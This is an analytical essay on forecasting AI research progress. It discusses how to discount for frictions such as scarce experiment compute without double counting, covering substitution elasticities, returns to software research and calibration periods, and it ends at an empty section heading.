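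O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, demonstrates the difficulty with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. Without friction it would produce 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but losses increase with effort, so it produces 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). An analyst who ignores the losses fits a straight line through the origin. With more data, the analyst becomes more certain of an efficiency that is too low. The estimate converges to 0.565 if the data cover efforts between 0.1 and 4, and to 0.529 if they cover efforts between 2 and 6.

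The estimate of 0.565 is still fairly accurate within its own range, because it includes the average friction there. At an effort of 2, it predicts 1.13 units of work, and the machine produces 1.18. If the analyst learns that friction takes 9% at that effort and deducts it, the prediction falls to 1.03, which is less accurate. Far outside the range, the mistake is to ignore the added friction. At an effort of 20, friction takes half the potential output, and the straight line predicts 11.3 units when the machine produces 6.5. Halving the prediction gives 5.65, which is too low because 0.565 already reflects a friction of 13%. Multiplying the prediction by (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.13) gives the correct 6.5. But to calculate the 13%, the analyst has to know the true efficiency of 0.65, which can't be determined from the fitted line.

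Statisticians call the gap between reality and a model's output model discrepancy. In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) add a flexible curve for this gap and estimate it together with a machine's efficiency. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate, but the efficiency remains uncertain however much data the analyst collects, because some discrepancy curve fits perfectly for any assumed efficiency. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true efficiency only when they add realistic assumptions about the machine's losses. In O'Hagan's version of these assumptions, losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort rises.

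Estimating how much a friction has slowed AI research requires evidence other than the overall growth rate. If the friction disappears at small scale, as coordination overhead nearly does in a team of two, small teams can show how fast research would go without it, provided their work resembles that of large teams. Sudden changes can also help. If a company doubled its researchers' computing allowance overnight with the same staff and projects, the jump in progress would show how much the shortage had been slowing them. It would be better to choose at random which teams get the extra compute, so that the comparison wouldn't depend on which teams managers favoured. Records of waiting time are easier to obtain, but they overstate the loss if researchers do other useful work while they wait.

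All of this evidence concerns f_h. A forecast also needs f_f, and O'Hagan thinks the discrepancy is even harder to know beyond the range of the data.

### Frictions that depend on people's choices

Even an accurately measured f_h may be a poor guide to the future if it reflects decisions that people will revise. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976. Statistical relationships depend on how people respond to their conditions, so a new policy changes the relationships that economists used to evaluate it. The standard example is unemployment, which tended to be lower when inflation was higher. A government could not keep unemployment low by permanently raising inflation, because firms and workers would come to expect the inflation and set prices and wages accordingly.

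AI companies similarly choose how much of a friction to tolerate. It makes sense to organise research around human researchers' time while they are expensive and scarce, but the same company has reason to change this once AI labour is plentiful and computing power is scarce. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), expects projects with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs less experiment compute. The model omits this shift, which Lifland cites as one reason to expect a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts. Companies could also add friction, for example by requiring more safety reviews once people no longer do the research themselves.

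The best response to the Lucas critique is to model the choice directly. *GATE* does this for investment by having a planner choose how much to spend on chips and research in each period, given their current costs. But the critique still applies to θ, β and λ, which stay fixed even as the economy changes completely. Recalibrating the model doesn't solve this problem, because it only ensures that the model fits past conditions.

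### When nobody can measure the friction

A forecaster may have good reason to expect a friction to get worse without knowing how large its effect was in the past. Making no adjustment is also a guess, because it assumes that f_f equals f_h. The *Discussion* of model discrepancy in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, recommends using expert judgement when there are too few observations to assess the discrepancy from data.

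The judgement is easier if the forecaster estimates the change in the friction rather than its level. Suppose f_h could be anything from 10% to 40%, but f_f will probably be ten percentage points higher. The correction factor is then 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 if f_h is 10%, and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 if f_h is 40%. The discount is therefore between 11% and 17%, despite the fourfold uncertainty in f_h. Discounting for the full future friction would take off 20% to 50%.

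Lifland makes such a judgement when he moves the median date in his timeline forecast from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and for data shortages. He made a similar adjustment with the group's previous model, from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate. This is only weak support for the adjustment, because he was judging by a newer model and not by the event itself. The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so a further delay for data shortages is justified only if data becomes a tighter constraint than the model assumes.

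He lowers some of the model's estimates but raises its 43% chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within three years. He puts it at 60%, mostly because the model omits the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

No historical test can show whether a rough discount is the right size, and small discounts compound. A forecaster who takes off 15% for each of five frictions reduces the predicted speed to 44% of its original value. If each friction had already slowed progress by 10% in the historical data, the correct figure would be 75%. If the forecaster publishes the assumed f_h and f_f for each friction, even as guesses, other people can at least find this error.

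## When a discount for scarce experiment compute is justified

Experiment compute was sometimes scarce in the historical data, but its supply grew quickly. Ho and Whitfill estimate that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year (a continuous rate of 1.3), while its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.85). Compute per employee rose by more than half every year. A software feedback loop on fixed hardware would reverse this trend, because the number of AI researchers would multiply while the compute for their experiments stayed the same.

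A forecaster who lowers the historical return to research because compute will be fixed isn't double counting. That return includes the help researchers got from growing compute, which the forecast has to remove. It becomes double counting if the forecaster removes that help twice, or deducts again for shortages that already slowed the researchers in the data.

### Taking the tailwind out once

The calculation needs an assumption about how labour and compute combine. The simplest is what economists call the Cobb-Douglas form:

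R = E^s × L^(1−s)

Raising experiment compute (E) by 1% raises research effort by s%, however plentiful cognitive labour (L) is, where s is compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill first estimate s at about 0.59 from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. When they count only research staff, include equity and use a broader definition of research spending, s rises to about 0.75. They use the average, 0.67.

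They put the growth of software efficiency at 1.1 a year, so

g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

If labour doubles while compute stays fixed, research effort rises by only a third of a doubling. The labour-only return is therefore

r_cog = 0.33 × 0.96 = 0.32

This is far below the threshold of 1. With λ at 0.6, each doubling of software efficiency after full automation would take about a third longer than the one before. The exact compute share hardly affects this conclusion, since r_cog is 0.40 with a share of 0.59 and 0.23 with a share of 0.75. At the same growth rates, r_cog would exceed 1 only if compute's share were below about 0.16.

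Forecasters can go wrong here in both directions, as four calculations from the same data show.

| Calculation | Result | Treatment of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software growth divided by labour growth | 1.29 | Tailwind left in |
| The same, multiplied by one third | 0.43 | Tailwind partly removed |
| Software growth divided by growth of both inputs, multiplied by one third | 0.32 | Tailwind removed once |
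| The previous result, multiplied by one third again | 0.11 | Double counted |

The estimate of 1.29 comes from attributing all progress to labour, and it implies acceleration. Multiplying it by one third still gives an answer about a third too high, because this accounts for fixed compute in the future but leaves the past growth of compute out of the denominator. A forecaster gets 0.11 by reading that scarce compute cuts returns to a third and applying that cut to an estimate that already includes it.

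The forecaster can get the right answer directly from the labour ratio by multiplying it by labour's share of the growth in research effort, which here is 0.28 out of 1.15, or about a quarter. The shortcut's factor of one third is correct only if labour and compute grew at the same rate. It discounts too little if compute grew faster, as it did at OpenAI, and too much if labour grew faster. In a field where labour grew at 0.6 a year and compute at 0.3, the right factor would be one half.

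All of this assumes fixed hardware. If compute for experiments and for running AI researchers kept growing at 1.3 a year after full automation, software efficiency growth in the same model would settle at about 1.8 a year, well above the historical 1.1. Hardware growth of about 0.8 a year would be enough to keep software progress at its old pace. A forecaster who expects data centres to keep expanding therefore shouldn't apply a discount for frozen compute.

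### What papers and headcounts stand for

Ho and Whitfill also divide their publication-based returns by three, which puts all of them below 1. Their median for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. Producing a paper takes both people and computers, so the number of papers may track the whole research input. If it does, the 1.89 is a return to both inputs together, and dividing by three is correct.

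If papers track only the number of people, the 1.89 still includes the effect of growing compute. With software growth of 1.1, it implies that papers grew at about 0.58 a year. Combining this paper growth with compute growth of 1.3 gives an r_cog of 0.35 rather than 0.63. Ho and Whitfill's article describes papers as a proxy for the number of researchers in one place and for the combined input in another. The older estimates by Erdil and colleagues count unique authors, which is closer to labour alone, so dividing them by three probably removes too little.

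The chess estimate of 0.83 needs different treatment again. Epoch AI counted tests as the research input, so the estimate measures the return to experiments. On fixed hardware, extra programmers could increase the number of tests only by reducing the compute each test uses.

Tadepalli's model explicitly excludes bottlenecks in experiment compute. The efficiency return of 1.07 therefore shows only whether AI labour can replace human labour fast enough if experiment compute never runs short. Adding Ho and Whitfill's compute growth and share lowers the return to about 0.27, and would lower even the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval from 2.52 to about 0.6.

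### Cheaper experiments are already in the estimate

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) objects that the number of experiments can grow even when hardware is fixed. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow, so the discount for fixed compute seems to disappear.

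But experiments also came to need less compute in the historical data, so the model has to include this effect in the past as well as the future. Suppose the true input is E multiplied by A. Effective experiments then grew at 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4 a year, research effort grew at 1.88, and r was 1.1/1.88, or 0.58. After automation, both inputs grow in proportion to A, so r needs no further discount, but it is still well below 1.

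The two versions of the model predict the same path. With λ at 0.6, β is 0.63 in the original version and 1.03 in the version with cheaper experiments. The original β is lower because the benefit of cheaper experiments partly hides how quickly improvements get harder to find. After automation, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.43) in both versions. A forecaster who takes the 0.96 from the original version and then drops the one-third discount because experiments will get cheaper counts that benefit twice.

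The objection is stronger if AI reduces the compute experiments need in ways that human researchers did not, for example by designing them much better or stopping failures earlier. It also matters more if compute sets a hard limit on the speed of research, which the Cobb-Douglas form rules out by assumption.

### Can labour replace compute?

How much compute limits research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. A Cobb-Douglas production function fixes σ at 1. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort on fixed compute approaches a ceiling however much labour is added.

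Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for progress to eventually accelerate depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, the same condition as when labour is the only input. If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's share must exceed β. If σ is below 1, β itself must be negative, which means improvements get easier to find as software advances. A fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion on its own, which they consider fairly implausible.

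To estimate σ, they collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they compared compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after they allow for errors in the data.

Their alternative version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models. Each such experiment needs more compute as models grow. The estimated elasticity σ is then −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

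Both results come from the same shift in spending. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies devoted more of their budgets to it, as they would if it could replace people. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because models grew so much. Measured this way, companies spent more on the input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it. Each version's results contradict the other's conclusion even after allowing for data errors, so more years of the same data wouldn't necessarily settle which is right.

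The data also have a weakness that affects the alternative version most. No company published its yearly research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (R² of 0.98) is partly mechanical. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources.

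If the baseline were correct, Whitfill and Wu argue, adding training compute as a control shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate completely. Forethought's argument against the alternative is that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If those experiments were an essential bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. The estimates therefore justify neither removing the discount for scarce compute nor replacing it with a hard ceiling.

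### Gains that appear only at large scale

Growing compute also raised the numerator of r, because some efficiency gains appear mainly in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test raised the total to about 76-fold.

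Much of the missing progress appears only in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one, although neither design had changed. At the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the gains they could account for extrapolate to 3,360-fold. (An earlier version of the study, which Tadepalli used, gave 6,930-fold.) On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the 3,360-fold gain comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales.

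As training runs grow, measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network at a time. If developers train them with ever more compute, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while they remain about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

Some of the software growth of 1.1 a year may therefore come from increases in training scale, and would end if training runs stopped growing. A company with large but fixed hardware could still discover the next transformer and get its full benefit at that scale, so it would be wrong to subtract 88% of the growth. Only the further growth in the benefit of known methods would stop. The study doesn't isolate that part for the years used to estimate the 1.1. If it were a fifth of the total, r_cog would fall from 0.32 to about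 0.26.

Whether this second deduction is double counting depends on how the compute share was estimated. Ho and Whitfill's 0.67 is based on spending and represents the value of compute for experiments. It doesn't cover the direct effect of larger training runs on measured efficiency, so both corrections can apply. A share estimated by fitting software progress to compute growth would probably reflect both effects. Lowering software growth as well would then deduct the effect of larger training runs twice.

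A method with large benefits at the frontier can also look unremarkable in a small test, so Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow both the discovery of better methods and the gains from using them. Yet they detected the transformer's growing advantage with models of fewer than 30 million parameters by comparing trends across several sizes, so small experiments can reveal at least some gains of this kind, although it helps to know in advance which method to test.

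The study's 3,360-fold figure depends on extending those trends far beyond the models trained for it, and small errors in the slope of the LSTM trend would change the figure considerably. The study also ends in 2023 and covers only training efficiency, so it can't show how much later advances in reasoning depend on scale.

### Numbers borrowed from other industries

Evidence from AI companies is so scarce that some forecasters take parameters from elsewhere in the economy. *GATE*, for instance, bases its elasticity of 0.61 between tasks partly on how capital and labour substitute for each other. Tadepalli borrows this number to describe how far automated research tasks can make up for those that still need people. The choice makes little difference there, because even with an elasticity of zero the capability return is about 1.35, which is still above 1.

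Other borrowed numbers matter much more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 in research because labour accounts for about 70% of American research and development spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that it accounts for about a third at OpenAI. Using 0.7 in the calculation above, with the same growth rates, raises r_cog from 0.32 to 0.78. The 0.7 comes from industries where researchers cost much more than their equipment, so it leaves out most of the compute constraint.

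The elasticity of substitution that sceptics borrow has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* acknowledges there is no good estimate for AI research and offers US manufacturing as a guide, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI considers this low enough to stop a software explosion before efficiency improves tenfold.

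Forethought couldn't find the calculation behind this claim and reconstructed it as a limit on speed. If research effort has a constant elasticity σ below 1, and labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, the greatest possible speed relative to today is

s^(−σ/(1−σ))

With equal shares for labour and compute and σ at 0.7, the maximum speed-up is about 5. Forethought gets about 6 because it rounds a related parameter, ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, from −0.43 to −0.4. With Forethought's figure, software progress could never be more than six times faster than it is now, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers, and rising difficulty would slow it further.

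This table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and adds the result for a compute share of two thirds, which is close to Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI.

| Elasticity σ | ρ | Maximum speed, equal shares | Maximum speed, compute share two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102 | 15 |
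| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1.00 | 0 | No limit | No limit |

Raising the share from a half to two thirds cuts the limit by more than half at σ = 0.71 and by three quarters at σ = 0.83, although Forethought treats the share as less important than the elasticity. Estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, so they could justify almost any limit from less than 2 to about 100.

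### Which factory frictions come with the 0.7

The borrowed figure comes from a working paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, in which Oberfield and Raval (2014) found that the elasticity for American manufacturing had been stable at about 0.7 since 1970. In the published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021) put it between 0.5 and 0.7 and found a slight decline. With equal shares, the revised range lowers the maximum speed to between 2 and 5.

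Oberfield and Raval compared plants in places where wages had differed for a long time, so their low estimate describes factories that have had time to adjust. Factories need years to install new machines, while AI researchers could reorganize their work in days, but discounting the estimate for slow installation would correct for a friction that is mostly absent from it.

The elasticity for individual plants is only 0.3 to 0.5. About a third of the total substitution happens between plants, because those that rely more on machines can undercut their competitors and take their customers when wages rise. An AI company might do something similar by moving effort between projects, but nothing suggests that the effect would be the same size.

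The clearest friction built into the factory estimate is a fixed set of production methods. Oberfield and Raval compare plants at a single time, when all of them can use the same technology. If higher wages led inventors to develop new labour-saving machines, the elasticity would lie somewhere between their estimate and 1. Forethought similarly argues that AI companies with millions of artificial researchers would look for research methods that use more labour and less compute. If that raised σ to 0.85, the maximum speed would be much higher but still limited, at about 50 with equal shares or 10 with a compute share of two thirds.

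Forethought also points out that economists usually estimate these elasticities where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them better or faster. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo was that raising every employee at an AI company to the level of its best would speed up progress sixfold. If compute limited the speedup to sixfold, that change alone would reach the limit. The survey is small and the answers are guesses, but they come from people who know how often they have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

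Forethought also argues that AI research could progress in several ways, such as through small experiments, better experimental design and software built around existing models, and that developers need only one that doesn't depend heavily on compute. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent to running a small experiment first. For these reasons, Forethought considers a maximum speed below 10 implausible and thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Forethought bases that range largely on conversations with researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

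Sceptics can answer that no known feature of AI research guarantees an elasticity of 1 or more. Epoch AI notes that AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress of any software field, with each growing roughly three to four times a year. It takes this as evidence that compute matters, but not of how far labour can replace it. The comparison supports counting compute in the denominator of r, but a forecaster who has already done so can't use it again to justify a second discount. Epoch AI also argues that decades of automated programming and better laboratory equipment produced no explosion in research. That argument predates the extensive automation that Anthropic reported in 2026, and it covers periods in which people still did most of the work.

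Avoiding a hard limit on speed wouldn't by itself make progress accelerate. There is no maximum speed at ρ = 0, the Cobb-Douglas case, but OpenAI's figures give an r_cog of 0.32 in that case. Forethought is more optimistic because it starts from a higher estimate of returns, which also counts improvements in capability. It still gives only a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

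A forecaster who adopts the factory elasticity should use it in place of the Cobb-Douglas assumption, not as a further discount on the corrected return. With σ at 0.7 and a compute share of two thirds, r_cog still starts at 0.32. It falls to about 0.15 once labour has grown tenfold relative to compute, and to about 0.06 after a hundredfold increase. We can't test this decline against historical data from AI companies, because compute per researcher was rising throughout the period.

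## How the calibration period decides which frictions and speed-ups are included

Until about 2023, people did almost all the work in AI research, so data from those years contain the frictions of human research and hardly any from working with AI. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Data from 2026 therefore reflect research in which AI writes much of the code and people lose time checking and debugging that code and learning to use the AI. Discounting for that lost time can be right in a model calibrated on the earlier data but can count it twice in a model calibrated on the later data.

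The SWE-bench Verified benchmark has AI systems fix problems in real software and checks the fixes with automated tests. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports in *Notes*, its informal research updates, that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass. A forecaster who starts from human-only data and adds AI programmers at their benchmark pass rate should therefore cut the AI programmers' contribution by about half to account for rejected code.

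Suppose the forecaster starts instead from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Merged code has already passed review, so halving the figure would deduct the rejected changes twice. The eightfold rise in code does overstate the gain in research, because people write more code when it takes less effort. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that it implies an individual productivity gain of somewhat more than twofold. A forecaster needs this conversion from code to productivity regardless of how they account for review.

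### Adding a speed-up that the trend already contains

A model can also double count AI's speed-up of research if it extrapolates a trend from years in which AI was already helping researchers, then multiplies that trend by AI's full expected speed-up. Suppose research was 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it during the calibration period, and will be 3 times as fast in the forecast period. The right multiplier is 3/1.5, or 2, because multiplying by 3 would count the earlier speed-up twice.

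Some critics of AI forecasts think this error is common. They argue that programmers' productivity has been rising for years, and that the capability curves would be flatter without that increase. The usual reply is that the effect on whole projects was tiny until recently. Even if engineers write code three times as fast, they still wait for experiments to run, and part of AI progress comes from larger computers. If AI sped up research as a whole by 5% in the calibration period, the correction is to divide by 1.05, which is too small a change to detect in such noisy data. This seems a fair defence of forecasts calibrated on data up to 2024, but it is much weaker for forecasts calibrated on data from 2026.

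The forecast depends a good deal on the assumed size of early speed-ups. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which lets AI assistance steepen the capability trend, puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A significant part of that difference comes from lower estimates of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated.

The choice of years can also change the trend. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by how long people need for them. It originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. For recent models, *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A forecaster can add AI's help to the slower trend, but before adding it to the faster one has to find out how much of the difference between the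 two AI's help already explains.

AI's help with research may explain little of the recent acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, when developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. One of its four measures, based on a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, in 2024 and late 2025 respectively, by a factor of about two. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's jump, so Anthropic's may also have come from reasoning training. If so, adding an AI speed-up to the recent trend wouldn't be double counting. The forecaster would instead have to worry that a new training method raised the trend in a way that won't be repeated.

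### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much each improvement in AI must help research for progress to accelerate without any growth in other inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Their condition is

return to research × proportional gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln A > 1

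They put the return to research at 1. They estimate the last term at about 6.5 from the relation between ECI scores and training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

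For comparison, they look at the period since coding agents appeared. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. Early estimates of the benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold productivity gain. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

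Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey by METR (2026) also suggests a smaller gain. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, who estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is only 4.4% per point. The starting point is uncertain too. METR (2026) found that in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. For a fourfold gain, starting from that slowdown instead of from zero raises the growth per point from 9% to about 10%.

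An average over 16 points can hide a change within them. As a made-up example, suppose the gain rose from 1 to 1.5 over the first ten points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last six. Productivity would then have grown by 4% per point at first and by about 18% per point later, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

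### Which frictions the 9% already includes

An engineer who reports a fourfold gain is presumably comparing a working day with AI to one without it, so the estimate should already account for the limits of today's agents and the time spent writing instructions, debugging and discarding failed attempts. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, then stalled after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Engineers who work with agents every day have run into this pattern, which does not appear in human-only data. Deducting any of these frictions from the 9% would be double counting.

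It is less clear whether the 9% includes slow adoption. It does if the survey reached a fair sample of staff, because those who seldom use AI pulled the average down, but not if mainly enthusiasts replied. It is also unclear whether the figure includes delays that fall on other people. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may leave colleagues with a long queue of code to review, and might not count their time when answering the survey.

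The 9% mostly leaves out the effect of scarce compute, because the survey asked about people's productivity, while the condition concerns total research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 2.9% per ECI point. Reducing the 9% to 2.9% is legitimate unless the forecaster has already replaced the return of 1 with a labour-only return.

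METR's survey needs different treatment because it asked how much more value people create with AI, as well as how much faster they work. AI might save days on an interactive dashboard that a researcher would never have built by hand. A measure of speed counts all of those days, so a forecaster should discount it for low-value work. An honest answer about value already excludes them, so applying the same discount to it would be double counting.

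### Estimates of past progress differ in coverage

The 15% threshold also depends on how fast software improved in the past. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach the same performance in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fell by two-thirds each year. Later estimates cover the whole process of building a model, including the training after pretraining. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose 3.5-fold a year, and in 2026 Ho estimated that it rose tenfold. The table shows what each estimate implies if research input tripled every year.

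| Estimate of progress | Coverage | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times a year | Whole process | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times a year | Whole process | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold figure, the 9% is above the threshold, so the same survey of engineers now implies acceleration. But a forecaster can't change only that figure, because the tripling of research input dates from before OpenAI's surge in AI coding. If the faster progress partly reflects that extra effort, the denominator has to include it too.

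The tenfold figure may also include some gains from larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how companies arrive at such numbers, using an invented example. A company trains a model in 2026 with three times the compute of its 2025 model. Its 2025 methods would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to match the result, so the apparent gain in efficiency is 10/3, or 3.3-fold. If the company instead tests the new methods at the 2025 scale, the gain is 2.5-fold. A forecast that assumes fixed hardware should use the second number, which lowers r by about a quarter. Davidson expects the real difference to be small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows little in that time. Estimates that span a decade need a much larger correction.

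Long calibration periods also include speed-ups from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Much of the trend in those years came from improving data, so a forecaster who expects good data to become scarce can discount that trend without double counting.

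Selection can distort any of these estimates even without frictions. Analysts usually infer efficiency by comparing models that used different amounts of compute, but companies choose how much compute each model gets. Whitfill raised this problem in a 2025 note on the threefold estimate. Suppose that, within a single year, models with ten times the compute also use methods that are 1.5 times better. The analyst sees a fifteenfold advantage and credits all of it to compute. If compute then grows fourfold and methods improve threefold over the next year, the analyst will estimate that methods improved only about 2.1-fold. If companies instead used better methods to save compute, the analyst would overestimate the improvement in methods.

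METR ran into a different selection problem when it repeated its study of programmers in late 2025. Returning participants now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower, and new recruits finished them 4% faster. The developers and tasks with the most to gain may have dropped out of the experiment, so the true benefit could be much larger. A forecaster should correct the measured speed-up for this before deciding on any friction discount.

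### The break in pretraining loss in 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models in November 2026. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in compute should make loss fall more and more slowly, so the acceleration needs an explanation.

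The choice of calibration period also gives forecasters very different baselines. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.70. Reaching that loss would take 2.7 years at the old rate, less than five months at the new rate, and 15 months at the average rate for the four years up to November 2026, which is a fall of about 0.047 a year.

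The average is the best baseline if the break happened because OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with spare compute to train on. In that case, an unusual friction slowed progress during the flat years, and its removal sped progress up during the steep months. A forecaster who uses only the steep months counts two years of research as if it had taken less than one. The figures fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

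If AI assistance caused the break, the new rate is the right baseline, and it already includes the assistance and its frictions. The forecaster should then add only further growth in AI's contribution. If larger training runs caused it, the new rate includes a speed-up from growing compute, which the forecaster must subtract when forecasting progress on fixed hardware. Toby Ord has suggested that the break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions that there is little test data and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into units. A forecaster who suspects an artefact should keep the existing baseline until there is better data.

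Even a real break in loss need not mean that capabilities are improving seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. The ECI and another capability index, the MCI, show no matching break. To explain this mismatch, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If this is right, a forecast of capabilities should take its baseline from the indices, and multiplying that baseline by seven would add a speed-up that capabilities haven't shown.

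### A rule for matching discounts to the period

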